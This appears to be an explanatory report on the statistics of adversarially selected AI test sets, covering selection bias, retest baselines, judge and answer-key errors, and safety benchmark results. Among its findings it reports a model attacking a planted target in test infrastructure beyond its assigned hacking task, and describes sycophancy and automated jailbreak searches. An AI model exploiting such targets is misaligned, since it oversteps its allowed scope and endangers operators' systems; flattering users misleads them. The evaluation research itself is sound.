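# What adversarially selected test sets can and cannot tell us about model safety

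## What is an adversarially selected test set, and why do safety evaluators use them?

An adversarially selected test set is a collection of test cases for AI models, each kept because a model failed it or because a search for failures found it. AI companies, testing firms and academic groups use these sets to check whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give harmful answers. Groups that measure what models can do also use them. "Adversarial" describes how the builders choose the cases, which may themselves be harmless. For example, a question about counting coffee mugs in a photograph qualifies if the builders kept it because a model miscounted.

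Because the cases are chosen this way, a model's failure rate on the set is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. A model that fails 40% of the cases might fail one in fifty of real users' requests, or one in a million.

### The parts of a safety evaluation

Every safety evaluation needs items, a model, a judge and a score. An item is one test case, usually a prompt or a scripted task, and the rule for scoring the response. The model responds to each item, and the judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a failure. The score is usually a failure rate, which is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe on a stated set of items.

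One example is Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025. Ten full-time red teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model) wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, and the final set contained 1,000 of them. One annotator rated each response, a second reviewed the rating, and any response that looked harmful was reviewed further. A response counted as "high harm" only if three safety specialists independently agreed that it was. The score was the number of high-harm responses out of 1,000.

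Language models answer with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request once and comply with the identical request later. An item's failure probability, for a given model, is the chance that the model fails it on one new attempt. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because each attempt gives only a pass or a fail. A model with a 5% failure probability on an item will pass four attempts in a row about 81% of the time.

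### When nearly every model passes

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on Scale AI's set, with 8 violations. The next five models had 10, 13, 14, 16 and 20. Scale AI reported margins of 8 to 11 violations either side of these counts, so the range for first place (0 to 16) overlaps the range for sixth (9 to 31), and the set could not reliably rank these six models. Mistral Large, with 37, and GPT-4o, with 67, had clearly more violations.

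Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one where the top models' scores are close to the highest level anyone has reached and too close together to tell apart statistically. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index runs from 0 to 1. The paper classes 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

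Scale AI's published counts give an index of about 0.92. That figure depends on the formula's heavy discount for large test sets, which counts 1,000 items as about 32. But even if every item counted fully, the gap between first and fifth would be only about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

A test item that every model passes gives no information about which model is safer. Suppose one model fails 0.1% of ordinary prompts and another fails 0.2%. On 1,000 prompts, the expected counts are one failure and two. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need roughly 23,500 prompts for each model. If the evaluator finds harder prompts, on which the same two models fail 10% and 20% of the time, about 200 for each model are enough. When three specialists have to read the worst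 responses, needing fewer prompts is most of the reason to select hard ones. This example assumes that the harder prompts raise both models' failure rates by the same factor, which the way people pick hard prompts doesn't guarantee.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets, harder examples, regular refreshes and adversarial collection. Larger sets were associated with lower saturation throughout their analysis. The evidence for adversarial collection is weaker, because it comes from a qualitative look at the minority of benchmarks that had resisted saturation. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

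They also point out that saturation can be good news, because models may cluster at the top after mastering the task. In safety testing, that would be the best possible result. But a near-perfect score doesn't show whether the models have become safe or the prompts have become easy compared with what a determined attacker would try.

### Four ways to build a selected set

In this report, the pool is the larger collection of candidate items from which a test set comes. The selector is the model, person or search procedure whose results determine which items stay. A selected set is a test set whose builders kept the items because a selector failed them or found them hard.

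By this definition, most of Scale AI's test set does not count as selected, however hostile its prompts are. The red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any particular model, and the person who chose the final prompts had not seen any model responses. This distinction matters because selection on failure, rather than hostile content, alters the statistics.

The oldest of the four methods starts with an existing pool of examples and removes those that are easy for a model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces this method through SWAG and HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues released SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, in 2018, and used stronger models as filters for its 2019 successor, HellaSwag. Text-generating models also wrote the wrong answer options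 in both datasets.

An algorithm called AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020, made the filtering systematic. It works in rounds:

1. The selector model turns each item into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the item.
2. The program splits the items at random, trains a simple classifier on one part, and has the classifier predict the answers to the rest. It repeats this with many different splits.
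3. Each item gets a predictability score, the share of those predictions that were correct.
4. The program deletes the most predictable items above a set threshold and starts again, until a round finds too few to delete or the set has shrunk to its target size.

The test set consists of the examples in the pool whose answers the simple classifiers could not reliably guess from the selector's representations. A different selector produces different representations and so may produce a different test set, a possibility Phang and colleagues later investigated.

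**People can write test items while a model answers them.** This method needs no existing pool of items. For Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, crowdworkers wrote examples for a task in which the model must decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from or contradicts it. The workers saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly, and they had an incentive to write examples that it got wrong. They wrote against BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time. In 2021 Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a permanent platform, Dynabench, so that collection could continue as models changed. Because instant feedback teaches writers how a particular model behaves, their items can be tailored to that model more closely than items filtered from a pool.

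A program can search for test prompts automatically instead of relying on a human writer. Typically, one language model rewords a request that the tested model should refuse in many ways, a judge scores each response, and the program keeps the wordings that came closest to getting the model to comply and varies them again. The search may run for thousands of rounds. Its results depend on its search budget, which is the number of attempts, queries or hours it gets, so finding no failures after a hundred attempts is a much weaker result than finding none after a million.

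**Failures from real use.** The last route starts with mistakes that users ran into. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a recent Google test set whose categories came partly from widely shared posts on X and Reddit showing leading models failing at elementary tasks. The team wrote new prompts for each category and kept a prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This rule is lenient, because a prompt that each model had just a 5% chance of failing on any one try would still get through about 64% of the time, assuming independent attempts. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, safety tests built around conversations that its earlier models handled poorly, also draw on real use.

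Sets of this kind are appealing because the failures in them happened to someone. But people post funny or startling failures, and Kelly and colleagues made "Shock Value" an explicit condition for keeping a prompt. Dull errors, and errors in conversations that users would rather keep private, are unlikely to be included.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known adversarially selected test set, tests capability rather than safety, so a failure is simply a wrong answer. It has 2,500 public questions, many at graduate level or beyond, in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, plus a private set held in reserve. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions, encouraged by a $500,000 prize pool (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

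Contributors had to test each question on the selector models before submitting it. Questions with an image were tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the organisers added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. If a question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question was allowed one correct response, in case a model guessed the answer. This rule is far stricter than the one for Humanity's First Exam, where a single error in twenty attempts was enough. GPT-4o also served as the judge at this stage. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that stumped the models. Those questions then went through two rounds of human review.

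When Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The questions were picked because the selectors had failed them. The selectors still scored above zero because their answers vary randomly, as described earlier, and a model that missed a question during selection sometimes gets it right on another attempt. Phan and colleagues left such questions in and warn against reading small movements near zero as progress.

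The exam has since become much less difficult for models. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with 55.5% on the text-only questions. That October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its overall index of model capability with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The original questions were selected to be hard for the models of 2024, and difficulty established this way is always relative to the models of a particular time.

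### Three purposes for one set

Evaluators use selected sets to find faults to fix, to rank models, and to estimate risk in use. They often use the same set for more than one of these purposes. The following sections examine how well selected sets serve each one.

Finding faults is the least demanding use of an adversarially selected test set. A developer who wants to repair a model needs examples of its failures, preferably of many kinds, and can start work without knowing how common each kind is. Scale AI used its prompts for this purpose as well as for its public ranking. It gave developers a breakdown of which tactics had worked against their models, and withheld the details from everyone else because attackers could have used them.

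Ranking models also requires that the comparison reflect the models themselves rather than which one was used to select the items, because a model that helped select them may face a set aimed at its own weak spots. Comparison is more complicated in adaptive testing, where models receive different items because each model's earlier answers determine its next question.

Estimating risk is the most ambitious purpose, and it needs two further ideas. The usage distribution is the mix of prompts that a model meets in real use, attacks included. The estimand is the exact quantity in the world that an evaluator wants a score to estimate. For risk in use, a natural estimand is the average failure probability over the usage distribution:

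risk per prompt = Σ q(x) · p(x)

where q(x) is the share of real traffic that consists of prompt x, and p(x) is the model's failure probability on it. A selected set is built to find prompts where p(x) is high. It supplies no information about q(x).

A model might fail on 0.01% of plain requests and 20% of disguised harmful requests. If plain requests make up 99.9% of its traffic and disguised ones the other 0.1%, its risk of failure per prompt is about 0.03%. A selected set made up entirely of disguised requests would give a failure rate of around 20%. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of almost 700 because the first measures failure across all traffic and the second measures failure on disguised requests only. If attackers then doubled their share of the traffic, the risk per prompt would rise to 0.05%, but the failure rate on the selected set would not change.

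## What does a failure rate mean when the items were chosen because a model failed them?

Suppose a developer runs a model once on each of 10,000 prompts and keeps the prompts the model fails. The model has a 0.1% chance of failing each of 9,900 prompts and a 50% chance of failing each of the other 100. The developer doesn't know which prompts are which.

The run produces about 60 failures, roughly 10 from the ordinary prompts and 50 from the difficult ones, so the failure rate on the pool is 0.6%. On the selected set of 60 it is 100%, because the developer kept only the prompts that the model failed.

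The developer runs the same model on the same 60 prompts again. The model almost certainly passes all 10 ordinary prompts, since it fails each of them only one time in a thousand, and it passes about half of the 50 difficult ones. It therefore fails around 25 of the 60, or 42%. If someone had labelled this second run "version 2", the developer would have reported that the new version fixed 58% of the known failures, although the model had not changed.

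Items picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when tested again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. A clinic that enrols patients on the day their blood pressure reads highest will usually see the average fall by the next visit, whether or not the treatment works.

### The expected failure rate on a second attempt

The 42% comes from a short calculation. Call the failure probability of item i pᵢ. The model fails item i in the first run with probability pᵢ, so the expected number of items kept is the sum of all the pᵢ. To count as a failure on the retest, an item has to fail twice, which happens with probability pᵢ² if the two attempts are independent. The expected number of such items is the sum of all the pᵢ². Dividing the second sum by the first, and writing E for an average over the whole pool, gives

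failure rate on a fresh attempt = E[p²] / E[p]

In the example E[p] is 0.00599 and E[p²] is 0.00250, and the ratio is 0.418.

E[p²] equals E[p]² plus the variance of p, so the same rate can be written as

E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The second term is the amount that selection adds to the failure rate. If every item in the pool had the same failure probability, the variance would be zero, and the model would fail the selected items at the pool's rate on a retest, because they would be ordinary items that it had failed by chance. If the model always passed some items and always failed the others, it would fail 100% of the selected items again. Most real pools presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and the developer can find out where only by retesting.

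A stricter developer might keep an item only if the model fails it k times in k tries. An item survives with probability pᵏ, and survives and then fails once more with probability pᵏ⁺¹, so the formula becomes

failure rate on a fresh attempt = E[pᵏ⁺¹] / E[pᵏ]

With k = 2, the example leaves about 25 prompts, nearly all of them difficult, and the retest rate is 50%. The second try removes the flukes, but an identical "new version" would still seem to fix half the set, because the set showed 100% failure when the developer made it. More tries don't help either. No prompt in this pool has a failure probability above 50%, so no selection rule can produce a set with a higher expected retest rate. Stricter selection also discards useful prompts, leaving only about three of the 100 difficult ones when k = 5.

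The same calculation works for more lenient rules. If w(p) is the chance that the rule keeps an item with failure probability p, the failure rate on retest is E[p·w(p)] / E[w(p)]. For example, a rule like the one for Humanity's First Exam, but with one model instead of five, would keep every prompt the model failed at least once in four tries. In this pool, that is about 133 prompts. The model failed 45% of the screening attempts on those prompts and will fail about 35% of fresh ones. The gap is smaller than before because the screening record now includes passes as well as failures.

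### Select on one run, score on another

The remedy is to select the items using one set of responses and compute the score from another. The developer selects the items, sets aside the responses used to select them, and runs the unchanged model on the items again. The score from this second run is the baseline for later versions.

Only the model used to select the prompts needs the extra run. A new version's first responses are already fresh, because they weren't used to choose the prompts. The error arises when a team compares those responses with the old model's logged failures. If a new version halves every failure probability, it will fail about 21% of the 60 prompts. Comparing that with the 42% baseline correctly shows a halving, but comparing it with the original 100% makes it look as if the team has eliminated about four-fifths of the problem.

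Retesting 60 prompts takes very little work compared with screening 10,000. A single retest is noisy, though. In the example, the measured failure rate would be within about 12 percentage points of 42% nineteen times in twenty. Ten attempts per prompt would reduce that margin to about 4 points.

If the developer turns off the model's randomness, the model will give nearly the same answer every time, and a retest on the same prompts will reproduce the first run. Any luck in the first result then comes from the exact wording of the prompt, and the model might pass a lightly reworded version, so the developer should retest on new wordings as well.

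OpenAI uses a version of this remedy for factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the new model, describes an evaluation built from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing a mistake. Because the conversations were chosen this way, the flagged responses were all wrong, at least in the users' opinion, but OpenAI does not use them as the baseline. It compares Astra's error rate with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a previous model, on the same conversations. It measures separately how often each model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did better on both measures.

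A fresh baseline removes only the false improvement. The 42% failure rate still applies to those 60 prompts, while the model's failure rate on the pool they came from is 0.6%.

### ImageNet, where researchers measured the effect

The best measurement of how much noisy selection can distort test results comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on its standard test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

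The models kept almost the same ranking on the new images, and those that scored higher on the old test set tended to lose slightly less accuracy. This didn't fit the suspicion that a decade of tuning against the old set had made models good at that set in particular. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were somewhat harder.

The team had tried to prevent that. Crowdworkers judged whether each photograph showed the labelled object, and the team used the share who said yes, called the selection frequency, to measure how clear the picture was. The team then chose new photographs so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

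Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the flaw in this step in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With only about ten workers per photograph, each selection frequency was a rough estimate, and the new candidates were on average less clear than the old test images. In a simplified version, a photograph is either clear, so that 90% of all workers would recognise the object, or murky, so that 60% would. Suppose 80% of the old images are clear but only 30% of the new candidates are. Among old images that exactly nine workers out of ten approved, about 97% are clear. Among new candidates with the same score, only about 80% are clear, and the rest are murky pictures that got more approvals than expected by chance. Matching images on the score therefore doesn't match them on clarity, which the score was supposed to measure.

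Engstrom and colleagues estimated that noisy selection accounted for roughly 70% of the average 11.7-percentage-point drop, which had looked like a failure of the models to generalise. The remaining 3.6 points were unexplained.

The ImageNet photographs were selected for looking clear and turned out harder than intended on closer inspection, while prompts selected because a model failed them turn out easier than they first appeared. In both cases, measuring the items again gives results closer to the average of the pool they came from. The 70% figure should not be applied to language models, because the size of the effect depends on the pool and on how noisy each measurement is. But ten crowdworkers judged each photograph, which is more measurements than many safety evaluators take for each prompt, and a selection rule based on a single response is about as noisy as such a rule can be.

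### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's system cards include scores from a selected set called the Production Benchmarks. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI made this set to replace its older Standard evaluation, which recent models had saturated. The set consists of multi-turn conversations in multiple languages, and language models judge the responses.

The 2026 cards are more explicit about selection. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling ideally, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI runs the tests on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT.

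OpenAI's July 2026 card reports the share of each model's responses that OpenAI's judge did not find unsafe. The table below converts the scores for four of the seven models into failure rates.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 4.5% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
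| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Hate | 19.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 7.4% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Gore | 20.0% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Sexual | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

These scores can't come from a run in which OpenAI kept only failures, because the column for the models used to select the items would then be full of figures near 100%. OpenAI also takes the older models' scores from recent snapshots, and warns readers against comparing figures across cards because its policies, judges and datasets change. So it probably hasn't made the crudest form of the error, which is to compare a new model's fresh score with the score an old model got when the items were selected.

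Chance is a bigger concern. The card's extremism scores match a set of 53 conversations in which GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.6 Sol failed two. If so, the apparent halving of the failure rate is a difference of two conversations. The gore scores fit a set of 65, of which GPT-5.5 failed 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19. The two smaller models in Sol's family, Terra and Luna, failed 26 and 27, so OpenAI had good reason to single out gore as the one category where the new series did worse.

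OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) handles the problem better by marking which changes are statistically significant. It uses a paired McNemar test, which excludes conversations that both models pass or both fail and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The new model scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories, but only the drops in gore and sexual content were significant. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, which is three new failures in 53 conversations. If either model were equally likely to be the one that failed, all three failures would come from the same model one time in four.

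Anthropic gave a similar caveat about frequency in the joint evaluation it published with OpenAI in August 2025, in which each company ran its own safety and alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic said it wanted to learn the most concerning actions the models might attempt if they had the opportunity, not how often such opportunities arise in the real world or whether the attempts would succeed. In the risk formula given earlier, the tests addressed p(x) in scenarios the companies had chosen, but did not estimate q(x), the share of real traffic.

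### What a gain between versions can show

If a new version does significantly better than a freshly scored old one, it handles these conversations better, and probably similar ones too. For a developer who built the set from known problems, this is the most important result.

A new version that fails less often on the selected set is not necessarily safer overall. Suppose that, of the 10,000 prompts, it fails the 100 difficult ones 10% of the time, down from 50%, but fails the ordinary ones 0.6% of the time, up from 0.1%. Its failure rate on the selected set is about 8%, compared with 42% for the old version when run again on the same set. But its failure rate on the whole pool has risen from 0.60% to 0.69%. The selected set contains almost none of the prompts where the new failures occur, because the old version rarely failed them.

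OpenAI's July 2026 card contains a mild example of failure rates moving in opposite directions on a selected test set and in ordinary use. Alongside the Production Benchmarks, which are the selected set, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 that were approximately representative of ordinary use, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic judge to label the results. On these conversations, the forecast rate of sexual-content violations rose from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Production Benchmarks, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 5.6% to 5.2%. Anyone who looked only at the Production Benchmarks would have had no reason to check for a rise, although the evidence for one is not strong, since OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once.

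A selected test set and live traffic showed similar improvements in one comparison of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-4o and the standard GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages that might draw out sycophantic replies, and the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In a random sample of responses from early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically against sycophancy, using conversations representative of real use, which may be why the improvements were so similar. The selected set gave roughly the right size for the change, but OpenAI knew this only because it had also measured live traffic.

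How much harder selected items are than ordinary ones depends on the model as well as on the prompts, so dividing by a factor measured on one model may not correct another model's score. OpenAI uses such a factor in a test of gender bias. The test has more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. They were chosen to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and OpenAI divides the result by 10 to get the published score. OpenAI would have to measure again to learn whether a factor that suited GPT-4o-mini also suits GPT-5.5 Instant. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the old version fails the selected set at about 70 times its rate on the pool, and the new version at about 12 times. For sexual content, the ratio between the failure rates on the benchmark and in the simulated traffic is about 110 for GPT-5.5 and about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More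 careful methods of reweighting a selected set also need information about ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. The card also includes results on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, which attacker models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI says is expected. Part of the gap exists because the prompts were written to defeat the earlier models, and the refusal rates alone don't show how much of it comes from Astra's real gain in robustness.

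### Underclaiming

A 100% failure rate can also be misread as showing that the model can't do the task at all. Samuel Bowman, a language-model researcher, made this a central complaint in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers eager to counter hype had begun to understate what language systems could do, in part by using adversarially collected test sets. An evaluator who searches long enough can build a set that a given system fails completely, even if the system is excellent on average. For example, a model that fails one prompt in a million will fail about ten out of ten million, and it will score zero on a test set made up of those ten.

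One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading-comprehension test and saw the average score of sixteen systems fall from 75% to 36%. The result was sound, but other researchers kept citing it as evidence about language systems in general after newer systems had become much harder to distract. Bowman worried that if experts keep telling the public that these systems barely work, people will be badly prepared for the harm that working systems can do.

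His argument is right about capability, where the question is usually how well a system does across a range of tasks. In safety, the question is often whether a model will ever do a certain thing, and one reproduced failure is enough to answer it. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in response to a prompt, and does it again when someone else tries the prompt, its probability of failing on that prompt is above zero no matter how the prompt was found. The failure has to be reproduced because a single observed failure could be a mistake by the judge. Even a low probability can be enough for an attacker, who can keep repeating a prompt that once worked.

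How much such a proof matters depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi is not very troubled that people can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such output is rare in practice, and so welcomes OpenAI's move towards measuring ordinary traffic. That seems reasonable for hateful statements, because one more does little damage and the total damage depends on how many there are.

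A high failure rate on selected items is harder to dismiss when a single failure could do serious damage. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and planted an easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone, however often it fails at its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at maximum effort without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of attempts, and in a slightly updated version of the test it tried to exploit the target 59.6% of the time. OpenAI stresses that these figures don't describe normal use, and they can't, because the company deliberately picked the hardest problems. But it built the test after a real security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

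## How many of the hardest items are mistakes by the judge?

Running a model again on the selected items shows which of its failures were flukes. It reveals few of the judge's mistakes, because a judge that misreads one response to a prompt will often misread the next one in the same way. If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will fail every time, and the item will look as hard as any in the pool.

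Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, of which 50 (0.5%) are unsafe. The judge flags all 50, but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses, or about 100. It has labeled about 99% of the responses correctly, yet an evaluator who keeps every flagged response ends up with about 150, two thirds of which are false alarms.

As the model gets safer, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the failures it flags. If the true failure rate falls to 0.05%, the same judge flags 5 real failures and the same 100 false ones, so about 95% of the flagged failures are false. Something similar has already happened with older capability tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' errors by hand on popular benchmarks, many of them nearly solved. On most of the benchmarks, wrong labels and bad questions caused more than half of the errors.

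An automated search that stops at the first flagged response can also end on a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, 100 independent attempts on a model that never fails would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. This is one reason attack success rates depend on the choice of judge.

### Stricter selection collects more errors

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested whether evaluators can remove false alarms by keeping only the items that many models fail. The test used ImageNet, the photograph collection from the previous section. People have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images twice, so Guo could apply any selection rule and count the wrong labels among the images that remained.

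According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. This last, strictest filter kept about one in five of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images it kept clearly belonged in a hard test set, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no model could name. When Guo showed the classifiers eight new crops of each of the kept images, they gave the original label 0.7% of the time, so a retest would have made these images look like the most dependable items of all.

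Errors don't always accumulate like this. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that a classifier got wrong, from which people picked out the clear pictures of single objects. When an annotator relabelled a sample for Guo without seeing the original labels, about 10% of the original labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The human check may have helped. Limiting the classifiers to 200 categories instead of 1,000 may also have helped, because Guo found far fewer wrong labels than expected when he applied the same limit to ImageNet.

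Guo's percentages are for photographs and shouldn't be applied to safety prompts. But the same mechanism should operate wherever several models share a judge or an answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked as failing, so several models failing the same item doesn't rule out a mistake in the key.

### Asking a second judge

The evaluator could instead have a second judge check the 150 flagged responses. If the second judge also wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, it will clear all but one of the 100 false alarms. That leaves about 51 items, of which 2% are false alarms.

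Real judges don't make errors independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that ratio, the second judge would wrongly confirm about 8 of the 100 false alarms, and 13% of the confirmed failures would be false.

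Even that may be too hopeful. Judges that err on 8% of items can err together at most about 12 times as often as chance predicts, but for judges that err on 1%, the limit is 100 times. The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.56. If that correlation carried over instead of the ratio, about 56 false alarms would remain, and more than half of the confirmed failures would still be false. The 2% is clearly a best case, though neither number is a forecast, because choosing between two responses is a different task from flagging unsafe ones.

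Choosing a second judge from another company doesn't help much. In the same experiments, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models with one another. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one were much less correlated (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy individually, while their majority vote was 68% accurate.

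Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on questions that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have managed 99.99%. Some of the shortfall may come from questions on which the people themselves were divided.

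Requiring agreement also discards real failures. If two independent judges each catch 90% of them, both catch only 81%, or about 40 of the 50.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions described earlier, was vulnerable to this problem. Contributors won prizes for questions that every model failed, and models will reliably fail a question whose answer key is wrong, whether or not its author intended the error. Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

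The organisers later audited the exam themselves for *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, revised the exam, and repeated the exercise on 200 more. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure is about 18%, or 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count. An outside audit in July 2025 had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

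The organisers say their rate is in line with other well-known benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives a much lower average of 3.3% for ten ordinary test sets, but that figure is a lower bound, and a photograph of a dog is easier to check than a graduate-level chemistry question.

Results in physics are similar. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only physics questions from the exam because they needed reliable questions for an experiment on monitoring AI reasoning. They found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles that the question didn't specify. The answer key used ten million, but one million is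 an equally standard choice, and a model that picked it would be marked wrong.

The most thorough revision is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide, so these counts don't show that nearly three quarters of the exam was wrong.

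GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original text-only exam and 43.3% on the corrected one. On only the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up about a quarter of the text-only exam, and most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by AI models to help find suspect items, so their corrections may lean towards the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

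Correcting the exam changed the scores much more than the ranking, and all seven models with published results kept their places. The ranking also changed little when Guo rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, another set built from classifiers' failures. Nearly a third of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers, but the best model's score moved by only about one point and the top ten models moved by at most two places. An evaluator who wants a ranking can therefore tolerate more bad items than one who wants to know how often a model fails.

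Bad items also matter more as models improve. GPT-4o originally got about 97% of the exam wrong, and would still get most of it wrong with corrected keys. Claude Fable 5 got 44.5% wrong in August 2026. If 15% of the keys are bad, they could account for about a third of its recorded errors.

### What a panel of judges removed in AdversaBench

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes a small automated search for failures, with a panel of judges to confirm each one. Khandelwal wrote 45 prompts, 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools. An attacker model reworded each prompt, for instance by adding a misleading detail or a conflicting requirement, and sent it to Llama 3.1 8B, a deliberately weak target. Three models, including the main attacker, voted on whether the response had failed, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. Each prompt got up to five attempts.

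All 45 prompts ended in a confirmed failure. The judges disagreed on seven of them, five in instruction following and two in tool use. In each case one judge voted to pass the response, and GPT-4o-mini sided with the other two. The panel may have rejected earlier candidates, since the results cover only the final failure for each prompt.

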